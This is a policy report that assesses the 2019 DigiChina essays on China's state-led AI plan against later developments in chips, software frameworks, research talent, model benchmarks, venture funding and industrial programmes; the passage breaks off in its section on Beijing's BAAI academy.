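# DigiChina's 2019 report on China's state-led AI plan

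## What did China's 2017 plan promise, and what was the DigiChina report?

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (AIDP). The plan runs to 2030, by which time China is to reach a world-leading level in AI theory, technology and applications. In October 2019 DigiChina published a special report, "AI Policy and China: Realities of State-Led Development", in which 14 specialists assessed the plan's progress. DigiChina is a project whose members translate and analyse Chinese-language sources on digital policy. Stanford University and New America, a think tank in Washington, had run it jointly since June 2019.

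Two of the plan's three deadlines, 2020 and 2025, have now passed, so both the goals and the specialists' expectations can be compared with what happened. The last deadline, 2030, is also when China's 15th Five-Year Plan ends. The specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) discussed that plan as the first since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips. China's leaders have also added newer AI policies to the old ones. In August 2025 the State Council issued a directive on "AI Plus", its programme for spreading AI through the economy. The consultancy Trivium China, in *The AI Plus initiative*, called it the country's most comprehensive blueprint for AI so far.

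In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) describe the years from 2017 to early 2020 as a "Go-Go Era" of ambitious goals, heavy investment and very little regulation. The DigiChina report came out near the end of that period, more than five years before the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the model that in Singer and Sheehan's view put Chinese AI at the global frontier.

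### How a State Council plan works

In *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), one of the report's essays, Thomas Lehmann explained that the State Council usually sets a general direction in its plans, often with few concrete steps, and leaves ministries and local governments to work out the measures.

The industry ministry followed the 2017 plan with its own three-year action plan, which has more concrete metrics than the original. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) provides the action plan in English. The science ministry and the city of Beijing announced a local programme in November 2018 and set up a research institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), with support from universities and companies such as Baidu and ByteDance.

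The 2017 plan does provide for some monitoring of progress. Its closing chapter puts a high-level leading group in charge of coordination and a new office in the science ministry in charge of daily work (English text in Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017, *Full Translation*). Officials are to assess the plan annually and at mid-term, and adjust it as the technology changes. The chapter on resources lists many funding sources, from state budgets to venture capital, but no amounts. One of the plan's basic principles is "market-dominant" development, under which companies choose the technical direction while the government guides, supports and regulates.

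At least fifteen central agencies helped draft the plan, according to Karman Lucero's *In China, Planning Towards AI Policy Paralysis* (2020). Chinese AI policy predated the plan. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) pointed out that Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan, and that a 2016 national plan had ranked AI sixth among 69 tasks for strategic industries. Ding argued more broadly that ministries, cities, laboratories and companies were each pursuing their own interests in AI.

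If China hit one of the plan's targets, the plan itself may have contributed little, because companies and cities were already moving in the same direction.

### The goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030

The plan sets goals for technology, industry and rules. The industry goals have separate figures for the "core" AI industry, which means firms whose main business is AI, and for "related industries", which means the wider economic activity that the planners expected AI to drive.

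| | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technology** | Overall technology and applications "in step" with advanced levels worldwide | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | Theory, technology and applications world-leading; China the world's primary AI innovation centre |
| **Industry** | Core above 150 billion yuan; related industries above 1 trillion | Core above 400 billion yuan; related industries above 5 trillion | Core above 1 trillion yuan; related industries above 10 trillion |
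| **Rules** | Initial ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas | Initial laws, regulations, ethical norms and policy systems; capacity to assess and control AI safety | More comprehensive laws, regulations, ethical norms and policy systems |

Only the industry row has numbers. At the exchange rate of the time, 1 trillion yuan was worth about $148 billion. Ding calculated that the core industry would have to grow tenfold in three years from a market-research firm's 2017 estimate to meet the 2020 target, which means more than doubling every year. After 2020 it would need to grow much more slowly, by about 22% a year to go from 150 billion to 400 billion yuan in five years, and then by about 20% a year to reach 1 trillion. The related industries would need to grow by about 38% a year to go from 1 trillion yuan in 2020 to 5 trillion in 2025.

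The plan has no rule for counting either figure. Ding called the line between core and related industries "fuzzy". In some Chinese plans, the core consists of companies whose technology is not tied to any one industry, while smart vehicles, wearable devices and robots are classed as related industries. Moving robot makers from one category to the other can change the result considerably, even if production stays the same. The industry goals can therefore be measured only after someone has chosen a definition, and careful people may choose different ones.

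A deeper problem with the technology goals is that nobody defined "in step" or "world-leading". Even the English wording of the 2030 goal varies. The translators wrote "the world's primary AI innovation center", but the government's English summary, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), has the softer "a global innovation center", which China could be without being the primary one.

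The plan provides a baseline for comparison. In 2017 the State Council ranked China second in the world for AI papers and patents, and among the leaders in voice and image recognition. It also admitted that the country lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and software, and had far too few top researchers.

The goals for rules are simpler to check, since a law either exists or doesn't. The 2020 goal was easy to meet because a couple of documents could count as "initial" norms "in some areas." The 2025 goal is more demanding because it includes laws and a working capacity to assess safety.

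### Three readings from 2017

The plan's four translators published an analysis alongside their English text. The analysis, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), has three signed parts, which differ a good deal in emphasis.

Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden, saw the plan as a legacy of central planning. In that tradition, leaders first identify the main tension of the age, which in 2017 was the gap between what Chinese people needed and what the economy could produce. They then derive layers of smaller problems from it, and AI was supposed to help with many of them. Creemers therefore saw the plan as closer to a wish list, with some passages included only to placate rival agencies. It was "not a moonshot", because a Moon landing is a single clear objective. Creemers still expected considerable resources to follow, but thought it would be a mistake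 to see a ploy for world domination in a document mostly about domestic problems, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country.

Paul Triolo, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Graham Webster, then at Yale Law School, argued that the plan served the interests of the science ministry, a "waning" body that had tied AI to virtually every other science programme of note and would get a new office from the plan. They doubted that officials would lead in substance, because private companies had the data and could pay for the talent. They expected Chinese efforts to be among the world leaders in several types of AI application by 2030, though perhaps not because of any government plan. This is about the closest the three parts come to a dated forecast. Triolo and Webster also credited the planners with an "uncommonly foresighted" recognition that AI would need laws and ethical principles.

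Elsa Kania took the state's ambitions for research more seriously. Kania pointed to a detailed agenda backed by sustained focus and significant funding, and concluded that China might have the potential to lead the world in AI, "potentially surpassing the United States in the process". Kania gave no date and presented this as a possibility rather than a prediction. Kania also reviewed the gaps in chips, talent and original research that the State Council had admitted, and thought China would depend less on foreign technology in the longer term.

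These readings are mostly compatible, since a plan can be a bureaucratic wish list and still have money behind it. The translators disagree about how much the state's own effort would matter. Kania thought it could help China take the lead, while Triolo and Webster expected companies to get there largely by themselves.

### The report of October 2019

DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* returned to that disagreement with two years of evidence. Its introduction opens with the three readings of 2017 and credits Chinese officials, businesspeople and researchers with "remarkable efforts" since then. It also gives a useful warning about the numbers, suggesting that the plan's drafters might acknowledge that their "specific dozen-year targets were educated guesses". This was DigiChina's surmise, not the drafters' admission, but it is surely right. Nobody in 2017 could have known the size of an AI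 industry in 2030, so narrowly missing or meeting a yuan target should not count for much.

The report ran to 45 pages, according to one of its contributors, Jordan Schneider, in *A Chinese 'AI Winter' on the Horizon?*. DigiChina then posted its eight pieces singly between 4 November 2019 and 30 January 2020, which is why some of them carry the later year. The pieces and their questions were:

- Lorand Laskai and Helen Toner, *Can China Grow Its Own AI Tech Base?* (2019): does China need its own basic software and chips to lead in AI, and can it build them?
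- Mei Nelson, *Debating China's AI Path* (2019): should the state or the market steer AI development, and should China chase foreign technology or find another route?
- Jordan Schneider, *Could an 'AI Winter' Be on the Horizon for China?* (2019): was a slump in funding and interest coming, after too many disappointed hopes?
- Benjamin Larsen, *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019): what happens when the science ministry picks leading companies to run open platforms, each for one area of AI?
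- Thomas Lehmann, *AI Politics Is Local*: how did Beijing turn the national plan into a local one?
- Johanna Costigan, *Four Specialists Describe Their Diverse Approaches to China's AI Development* (2020): how do researchers who work on measurement, surveillance, warfare and ethics each see AI in China?
- Siodhbhra Parkin, *How AI Can Better Serve People With Disabilities in China* (2019): what could AI do for a group whose need for supportive technology the 2017 plan leaves out?
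- Karman Lucero, *In China, Planning Towards AI Policy Paralysis*: does tighter Communist Party control leave officials enough room to regulate AI well?

In February 2020 DigiChina began a second special report, on ethics, governance and strategy. The first article, by Muyi Xiao, was about automation and China's shrinking workforce. Scarlett Ho's article on technological self-reliance followed in December. DigiChina lists only those two articles and invites readers to check back soon for more.

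### How to judge what the contributors expected

The best advice on comparing countries on AI comes from Costigan's interview with Jeffrey Ding, then a doctoral student at Oxford, who recommended specifying what you are trying to compare. Ding thought all existing attempts to rate countries on AI were poor, since a nation's overall ability is a "fuzzy concept". The most advanced parts of Beijing may be well ahead of parts of Iowa, but you can't infer much about China and the United States from that. People also tend to look at eye-catching products and forget the layers underneath, where companies such as Google and Facebook were building the basic architectures.

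Ding's 2018 study includes an index of each country's share of the world's AI capability, built from measures of hardware, data, research and the commercial sector. China scored 17 out of 100 and the United States 33, with China behind on everything except data. Ding called the index a first-cut estimate, and the gap depends on how the factors are weighted. The same figures could put the two countries level if data were weighted more than four times as heavily as each of the other factors. That sensitivity is a good reason to assess chips, software, models and research separately instead of asking whether China has "caught up".

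Another difficulty is that the contributors made few predictions with dates. Some of their claims are conditional and can be tested only if the condition was met. Laskai and Toner, for example, wrote that Chinese researchers would have good reason to build their own platforms if the United States closed off its AI ecosystem. Larsen, Schneider and Lucero all ended by leaving open whether the government's efforts would work.

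This report uses four verdicts. An expectation is *borne out* if events matched it in substance, and *not borne out* if events went the other way. It is *partly borne out* if only some of it happened, or if it happened much later or more weakly than the contributor expected. Open questions and claims too vague to test *cannot be scored*, however they look today.

Several of the essays consist largely of views that the contributor translated from Chinese investors, scientists and officials, so an expectation in an essay may not be the contributor's own. Schneider's pessimists are the clearest case. If the slump never came, the investors who expected it were wrong, and Schneider only passed on their warning.

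## Could China build its own AI software, chips and research?

When Lorand Laskai and Helen Toner's essay appeared in DigiChina's report in November 2019, China had several AI companies worth billions of dollars, all reliant on American software and chips. Laskai and Toner thought this dependence could keep China from reaching the world-leading level that the 2017 plan promised. They were right that it would be hard to escape. Chinese companies now supply about half of the AI chips sold in China, but chips from the American company Nvidia still dominate the training of the most advanced models. However, dependence has held Chinese models back less than Laskai and Toner expected, as the best ones trail American models by only a few months.

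### The argument of 2019

Laskai and Toner began with frameworks, the software toolkits for building and training AI models. Most of the world used Google's TensorFlow or Facebook's PyTorch. PaddlePaddle, from the Chinese company Baidu, trailed both by a factor of 3 to 10 on various measures of activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. Good usage figures didn't exist, so they also looked at informal signs, such as a Chinese forum thread comparing frameworks in which only PaddlePaddle's official account defended it. They expected the gap to be hard to close because researchers want to use the same framework as their collaborators, and popular frameworks are better maintained.

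China's position in chips looked just as bad. Chinese AI chips were largely confined to inference, which means running a finished model. Training a model on data usually needs more powerful chips, and developers everywhere relied on Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) for it. The Chinese company SenseTime had 14,000 GPUs in one computing centre. The likely successors to the GPU came from three American companies, Google, Intel and Xilinx. Even China's celebrated chip start-ups depended on foreign designs. DeePhi had built its processors on Xilinx's technology, and Xilinx bought the company in 2018. Horizon Robotics, called the "Intel of China", had built its main design on an Intel chip.

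Laskai and Toner thought that China would have to contribute new ideas to solve the problem, not just copy TensorFlow, and that its basic research was weak. Chinese AI papers had much less citation impact than American or European ones. When they asked deep-learning researchers about significant recent contributions from Chinese labs, the researchers could usually name only residual networks, a 2015 training technique from Microsoft's lab in Beijing. Its lead author had since moved to Facebook in California. By one estimate, almost three quarters of Chinese-trained AI researchers ended up abroad. The best researchers want to work with each other, which makes it hard to start a great lab from nothing. Chinese investors also preferred applications that would sell quickly.

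The venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee thought none of this mattered much. He argued that the big breakthrough, deep learning, had already happened, and that the winners would be whoever applied it best. Laskai and Toner replied that AI advances through a steady stream of medium-sized improvements, which come from labs that do fundamental research.

Lee's argument also assumed that China would keep its access to foreign technology. The US Commerce Department put the Chinese telecoms company ZTE on its Entity List in April 2018 and added Huawei in 2019. Exporters need a licence to send certain goods to organisations on the list. Tan Tieniu, a senior Chinese scientist, warned the national legislature that China could face a "ZTE moment" in AI.

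In the 1990s, Chinese government scholars called for home-grown alternatives to Western computer systems, but two decades later the country still had no credible rival to Windows or to Intel's processors. Laskai and Toner thought AI might turn out differently because the American measures had given Chinese companies the same interest in self-reliance as their government. They concluded that if the United States closed off its AI ecosystem, China would have reason to build its own, "no matter the costs".

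### Three routes to a Chinese chip

If China did build its own chips, it could go about it in several ways. Mei Nelson's essay for DigiChina took three routes from a 2016 interview with Sun Ninghui, who directed the Chinese Academy of Sciences' computing institute:

- **Re-innovation** means importing a technology, learning how it works and improving on it. Nelson's example was the joint venture between the Chinese computer maker Sugon and the American chip designer AMD.
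- **Overtaking on the curve** means following the same technical track as foreign competitors and looking for a chance to pull ahead. Loongson did this with a general-purpose processor whose design drew on MIPS, a less common American architecture.
- **Alternative routes** means avoiding the competitors' track altogether. Cambricon, a start-up with money from Sun's institute and Alibaba, released a specialised AI processor in 2016 instead of taking on Qualcomm in its existing market.

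China's policy of developing its own core technology, known as indigenous innovation, is loose enough to include all three. Many industry leaders preferred alternative routes, but official policy and the criteria for a prestigious state-backed AI award still centred on re-innovation. Nelson pointed out that a researcher could believe in an alternative route and still choose re-innovation because it was politically safer.

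### Frameworks: the Americans kept their lead

Chinese developers still preferred the American frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow in 2025, according to *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a study by the Berlin think tank MERICS. PaddlePaddle had found a fair number of users in Chinese industry. MindSpore, the framework that Huawei announced in 2019, had done worse. A search for it on Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing site, returned 684 results, against more than 10,000 each for PyTorch and TensorFlow. Huawei runs MindSpore's development on Gitee, so the comparison should, if anything, favor MindSpore. Huawei joined the foundation behind PyTorch in 2023 and writes extensions so that PyTorch will run on its chips.

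Laskai and Toner were therefore right to expect that network effects would protect the established frameworks. Their larger worry was that China could hardly become a world leader in AI while relying on American ones. So far that reliance has done little to hinder China, because anyone can download and modify the code. MERICS thought the US government probably could not cut off China's access to it.

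CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, makes Chinese developers dependent on American software, but the 2019 essay never mentioned it. Developers have written most AI models for CUDA, so moving a model to another company's chips takes work. Huawei built an alternative, CANN, but MERICS reported frequent crashes, and a model adapted to one generation of Huawei's chips may need large changes for the next.

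### Chips: half the market, but little of the hardest work

In 2024 Huawei sold about 200,000 AI chips, while Nvidia sold Chinese customers more than a million H20s, then the best chip it could legally offer them. By the first half of 2026 the gap had narrowed, with Nvidia holding 34% of China's market for data-centre AI chips and Huawei 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), which reports the same figures, puts Alibaba's chip unit at 7%, Cambricon at 5%, Baidu's at 4% and Hygon at 3%.

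These percentages count chips rather than computing power, so they overstate the Chinese suppliers' position. Huawei's flagship system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same amount of computing, according to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) for the research firm Rhodium Group.

The division that Laskai and Toner described between training and inference also still holds. For inference, a full version of DeepSeek's model can run on chips from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese companies. For training, DeepSeek considered the Ascend 910C inadequate when it was Huawei's most advanced AI chip, according to MERICS. Li (2026) made the same distinction in July 2026 in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. Laskai and Toner's view that China had no clear way to escape its reliance on American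 chips is *partly borne out*, because China can now do much of its inference without them but still needs them for frontier training.

The tightest limit now is manufacturing, which the essay hardly touched. Huawei can design a competitive chip, but its factory partner SMIC struggles to make enough of them. Chip generations are named in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer ones, and SMIC is stuck at about 7nm because it can't buy the best equipment. Goujon and colleagues calculated that Taiwan's TSMC has more than 11 times as much capacity in generations beyond 7nm as SMIC and Huawei have at 7nm. They estimated that China could produce enough processors for 1.2 million of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2027 on pessimistic assumptions, or more than 6 million if half of the chips worked and half of the 7nm capacity went to Ascend. Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the year to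 the third quarter of 2025.

Even 6 million processors would be of little use without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Two South Korean companies and one American company control the world market, and American rules ban sales to China. The Chinese memory maker CXMT was aiming to mass-produce an older generation of this memory in 2026, but Goujon and colleagues wrote that its ability to do so was unproven.

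None of Nelson's three routes has clearly won. Hygon, which grew out of the Sugon venture with AMD, has 3% of the market, and Cambricon, which took the alternative route, has 5%. Huawei is far ahead of both and mixes the routes, competing directly with Nvidia but with its own chip design and software. Its lead may come as much from its access to factories as from its technical strategy, since MERICS reported that Huawei could use up to 70% of SMIC's capacity. This part of the essay cannot be scored because Nelson described a debate and did not forecast a winner.

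### The export controls as a test

The United States restricted China's access to advanced computing hardware in stages. It added Huawei to the Entity List in 2019, and later rules stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced chips, chip-design software and chip-making equipment, and it tightened those rules in 2023 and 2024. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence even for Nvidia's H20 chip.

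The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme in January 2025, but four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, nevertheless describes a clear long-term trend towards tighter control.

The latest step took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, which gave them computing power without having to import the chips. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, described the new rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions. Exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance",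 an official measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022. That is very little for training a frontier model. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, with an exception for American-owned operators.

Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its competitor Z.AI missed a November release date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One source partly blamed American companies' better defences against distillation, in which a developer trains a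 model on the answers of a stronger one. The new rule could delay GLM-5.5 further, into 2027.

Laskai and Toner's conditional claim has held for chips, which the United States closed off and China set about replacing. In 2024 the Chinese government announced a third phase of its main semiconductor fund, worth 340 billion yuan, up from 139 billion in the first phase. Goujon and colleagues found that China's five largest makers of chip-making equipment have recently grown by 36% a year on average, while the top five foreign suppliers' sales in China shrank. By contrast, the United States left access to its software frameworks open, and most Chinese developers kept using them. The comparison is imperfect because the Chinese state has also spent far more on chips than on frameworks.

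The phrase "no matter the costs" describes the government better than it describes the companies. Chinese labs have kept using Nvidia chips wherever they could buy, rent or, in some cases, smuggle them.

### Research and talent improved more than expected

The 2019 essay seems too pessimistic about research, even for its own time. China's share of the world's highly cited AI papers passed the American share in 2016 and reached about 40% in 2021, according to data from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that MERICS cites. This is consistent with the low citation impact that Laskai and Toner reported, because a country that publishes a huge number of papers can have a low average and still produce many of the most cited ones. A considerable share of China's highly cited papers had American co-authors, but papers without them account for much of China's gain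 on the United States.

Chinese labs have also added to the list of contributions since residual networks. DeepSeek's papers on efficient training have advanced the state of the art. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses a technique called Attention Residuals, which reworks the residual connections introduced in 2015. The technique reportedly makes training about 25% more efficient for less than 2% more computing.

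The brain drain has eased too. In 2022 a quarter of the world's elite AI researchers had a first degree from a Chinese university, and the share of top researchers working in China had risen from 11% to 28% in three years, according to figures from the think tank MacroPolo reported by MERICS. These figures are four years old and may not cover the same group as the older estimate that almost three quarters left, so the two shouldn't be compared directly. DeepSeek has since shown that a lab staffed mostly by people who studied in China can compete near the frontier.

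Great labs still attract great researchers, as Laskai and Toner argued, but computing power is now a large part of the attraction. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China's gaps in talent, models and applications all stemmed from its shortage of computing power. A lab with few chips can run fewer experiments, so its staff learn less, and ambitious researchers go where they can try more. Laskai and Toner were partly right to be pessimistic about China's research, which was weak but has caught up more than they thought likely.

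### DeepSeek-R1 and the gap between models

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that worked through a problem at length before answering. Its weights were open, so anyone could download and run it. By March it ranked sixth on Chatbot Arena, where volunteers compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. DeepSeek reported using only 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a type the United States had banned from export to China in October 2023. Others believe the company had access to many more chips.

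Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that R1 was 130 days behind closed models. For each open model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index of many tests.

Others have measured the gap differently. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity.

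| Measurement | Open models compared with closed ones | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 at release | 130 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Leading open models | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Leading open models | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?*, May 2026 | Open models on public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, May 2026 | Open models on private tests | 8–10 months |
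| Barry, 2026 | Z.AI's GLM-5.3 on cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Most of these figures compare open models with closed ones, but they are still a fair guide to the gap between China and the United States, because Chinese companies make the strongest open models and American companies the strongest closed ones. Goujon and colleagues compared the two countries directly using Epoch's index and found a similar gap. They reported that Chinese models have trailed American ones by 3 to 14 months since 2023, and that every model that advanced the frontier in that time was American. The United States also released more notable models in 2025, 45 to China's 31.

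The private tests probably measure the models' capabilities better, since developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen. If so, the true gap may be more than half a year.

A lag measured in days also depends on when models are released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, only because 29 days had passed. On that date it scored 337 on Raschka's chosen index, against 368 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind, so China leads by about three months among models that anyone can download.

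Even a short lag can matter. Anthropic's Mythos model can find large numbers of unknown security flaws in software, and Chinese organisations can't fix those flaws until Chinese models find them too. Zhou Hongyi, head of the Chinese security company 360, has called this "one-way transparency". Mythos is also good evidence against Kai-Fu Lee's view that only implementation still mattered, since the labs that kept doing fundamental research kept producing abilities that others lacked.

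### Did China meet the technology goals?

China partly met the 2020 goal of being "in step" with advanced levels worldwide. It had excellent applications and a large share of the best papers. But Nelson reported that in May 2019 the computer scientist Gao Wen still listed basic theory, original algorithms, core components, open-source platforms and high-end talent as shortcomings. The State Council had admitted much the same weaknesses in 2017. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Chinese developers spent a couple of years catching up, which they would not have needed to do if the country's overall technology had been in step.

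China also partly met the 2025 goal. Some Chinese technologies and applications were world-leading by then, as planned. Chinese open models accounted for 41% of 2025 downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, compared with 31% for American ones. The plan also called for major breakthroughs in basic theory, but the case that China achieved them is much weaker. DeepSeek's R1 was a remarkable piece of engineering, but it mostly combined existing techniques.

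As worded, neither goal required China to do without foreign suppliers, although other parts of the plan stressed indigenous innovation. If the goal had been independence in chips, China would have missed it in 2025 and would still miss it today. It has good models partly because its companies found ways to use American hardware and, through distillation, American models. Goujon and colleagues think it is hard to tell how much of China's progress depends on these inputs. The 90-day deadline for overseas data centres expires in mid-February 2027. If the US government enforces it strictly, the next few Chinese model releases should make that dependence clearer.

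## Did state backing produce the AI industry that the plan called for?

China's core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to the government. That is three times the plan's goal for that year and above its goal for 2030. The figure uses a broad definition, but China probably passed the 2025 goal under a stricter definition too. It is harder to tell how much of this the state produced. Government money now dominates Chinese venture capital, and government contracts seem to have helped at least one branch of AI, facial recognition. But DeepSeek and Moonshot, which make some of China's best models, started with private money, and neither existed when the science ministry picked its "National AI Team".

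### Venture capital or the state?

Mei Nelson's essay for DigiChina reported criticism of the state's role in AI. Xu Chenggang, who directed a research centre at the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, argued in 2019 that a state-run system does not work for AI. Because the field was new and uncertain, Xu wanted experts to decide what basic research to fund and venture capitalists to allocate the remaining money. Xu also blamed the state's incentives for the many Chinese papers that nobody cited, since institutions often judged researchers by how much they published. Liu Yadong, who edited the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, wanted the government to set fair rules for competition instead of planning. Nelson thought the state was very unlikely to reduce its role.

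The investors whom Xu wanted in charge feared an AI winter, a slump in funding and interest, according to Jordan Schneider's essay for DigiChina. One anonymous investor complained that customers' data was mostly useless. At a tyre factory in Zhejiang, workers had to climb dusty piles of tyres to record faults, and some made up the records. Selling AI to businesses also meant custom projects that didn't scale. A cloud salesperson borrowed researchers for a six-week trial that failed, and the researchers didn't answer when asked again. Wang Sen'ao, an executive at a media company, advised start-ups short of cash to study government documents and change their businesses to fit them. A year-old company could get nearly $1 million in subsidies that way.

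Investment slumped, but not when the investors expected. The table combines figures from KISTI, a South Korean research institute, with figures that Sheehan's *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* took from a Chinese investment database.

| Period | Deals | Amount invested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 965 | 148 billion yuan | KISTI |
| 2020 | 723 | 147 billion yuan | KISTI |
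| January–July 2021 | 506 | 184 billion yuan | KISTI |
| All of 2021 | 974 | about $25 billion | Sheehan |
| 2024 | 510 | $8.6 billion | Sheehan |
| January–early September 2025 | 507 | $5.7 billion | Sheehan |

Only figures from the same source are worth comparing. The Shenzhen AI Industry Association counted 90 billion yuan for 2020, according to Synced's *Shenzhen AI Industry Association White Paper* (2021). Intel and Deloitte counted 175 billion for the same year, according to China Internet Watch. They also reported a 73.8% rise in 2020, which implies about 101 billion yuan in 2019. That would make 2019 a weak year followed by a quick recovery.

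Investment fell sharply only after 2021, dropping by about two-thirds in three years. Sheehan blames the government's crackdown on technology companies, the Covid lockdowns of 2022 and mixed signals about AI, among other things. None of these was on the investors' list in 2019. The forecast of an AI winter is *partly borne out*, since investment fell but ChatGPT's appearance in the middle of the slump increased interest in AI.

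Wang Sen'ao's advice has held up better. As private and foreign investors withdrew, the state took their place. According to Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, foreign investors took part in 54.8% of Chinese venture capital deals by value in 2018 but only about 20% in 2023. By 2024, state-owned capital made up 82% of new contributions to venture funds. In January 2025 two ministries set up a 60-billion-yuan national AI fund, and within a year the government added a 100-billion-yuan fund for start-ups in several priority sectors.

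The start-up fund blurs Xu's contrast between the state and venture capital, because it invests in regional funds, which invest in smaller funds that private venture capitalists usually run. Venture capitalists therefore often choose the companies, but with the state's money and under its conditions. The national funds can nominally wait 15 to 20 years for a return, but local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave. Private investors are impatient too. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals let the investor demand the money back, with interest, if the company misses a target such as a stock-market listing.

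Wang found plenty of waste. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, many nearly identical, and many data centres have stood idle or run at 20–30% of capacity. But the competition also cut the price of using a model by more than 90%, which helped the technology spread. Wang compares this with electric cars, where about 400 of 500 Chinese ventures closed and the survivors became very competitive abroad. Xu's view is *partly borne out*, because the system wasted money much as Xu would have expected but still produced strong companies. Nelson's expectation that the state would not step back is *borne out*.

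The sums that officials announce can overstate actual spending. China's government guidance funds, which invest state money in favoured industries, have 7.7 trillion yuan in commitments, more than they have received or spent. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the Chinese government spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, when some people believed it was spending tens of billions. Ding cites a $15 billion AI fund in Tianjin that commentators compared with yearly American research budgets, although the $15 billion was neither a yearly figure nor money actually spent.

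### The National AI Team

The science ministry also tried picking companies and giving them access to public data and services. According to Benjamin Larsen's essay for DigiChina, the ministry endorsed four companies in November 2017 to build open platforms: Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. SenseTime joined in 2018 for computer vision, and by August 2019 there were 15 platforms. The chosen companies were to share data and software with smaller ones. In return, Baidu got places to test its cars, Tencent got public medical data and SenseTime got access to surveillance systems.

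Larsen thought companies would probably have built such platforms without central planning. Larsen also warned that the programme's political side could hurt the companies in advanced foreign markets. In October 2019, a month before the essay appeared, the US Commerce Department added five team members (SenseTime, iFlytek, Megvii, Yitu and Hikvision) to its Entity List, which already included a sixth, Huawei. But it added the five for their role in the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, and would probably have done so even if they had never joined the team. The warning is partly borne out, because several members did run into trouble abroad, but mainly over their work for the police.

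Many of the early members still do well in the areas the ministry assigned them. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) describes iFlytek as the national leader in Chinese speech and language technology, SenseTime as one of China's largest vision platforms, and Baidu as the operator of some of its largest self-driving trials. Their success is weak evidence that the programme worked, because the ministry chose companies that were already ahead.

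The companies that changed China's standing in AI came from outside the national team. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, first funded it with money from a hedge fund, High-Flyer. Moonshot raised money from venture capitalists and from two members of the team, Alibaba and Tencent. Both start-ups date from 2023, so the ministry could not have chosen them in 2019. Still, a list of areas such as smart cities and medical imaging had no obvious place for a company that wanted to build a general model. Officials have since widened their choice, and in February 2026 RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, described start-ups as the new "national champions". Larsen left open how much the platforms would help smaller companies, so that part of the essay can't be judged right or wrong.

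### Beijing's academy and the pilot zones

BAAI, Beijing's state-backed research institute, came closer to what Xu wanted for basic research. According to Thomas Lehmann's essay for DigiChina, BAAI planned to support 300 leading AI experts over three years. They would get a generous stipend and could work on anything outside an unpublished list of excluded projects. When the essay was written, BAAI had accepted 65 experts, only four of them from private companies. Lehmann thought this arrangement could be ideal if progress came from experts free of market pressure, but he left open whether it would produce results.

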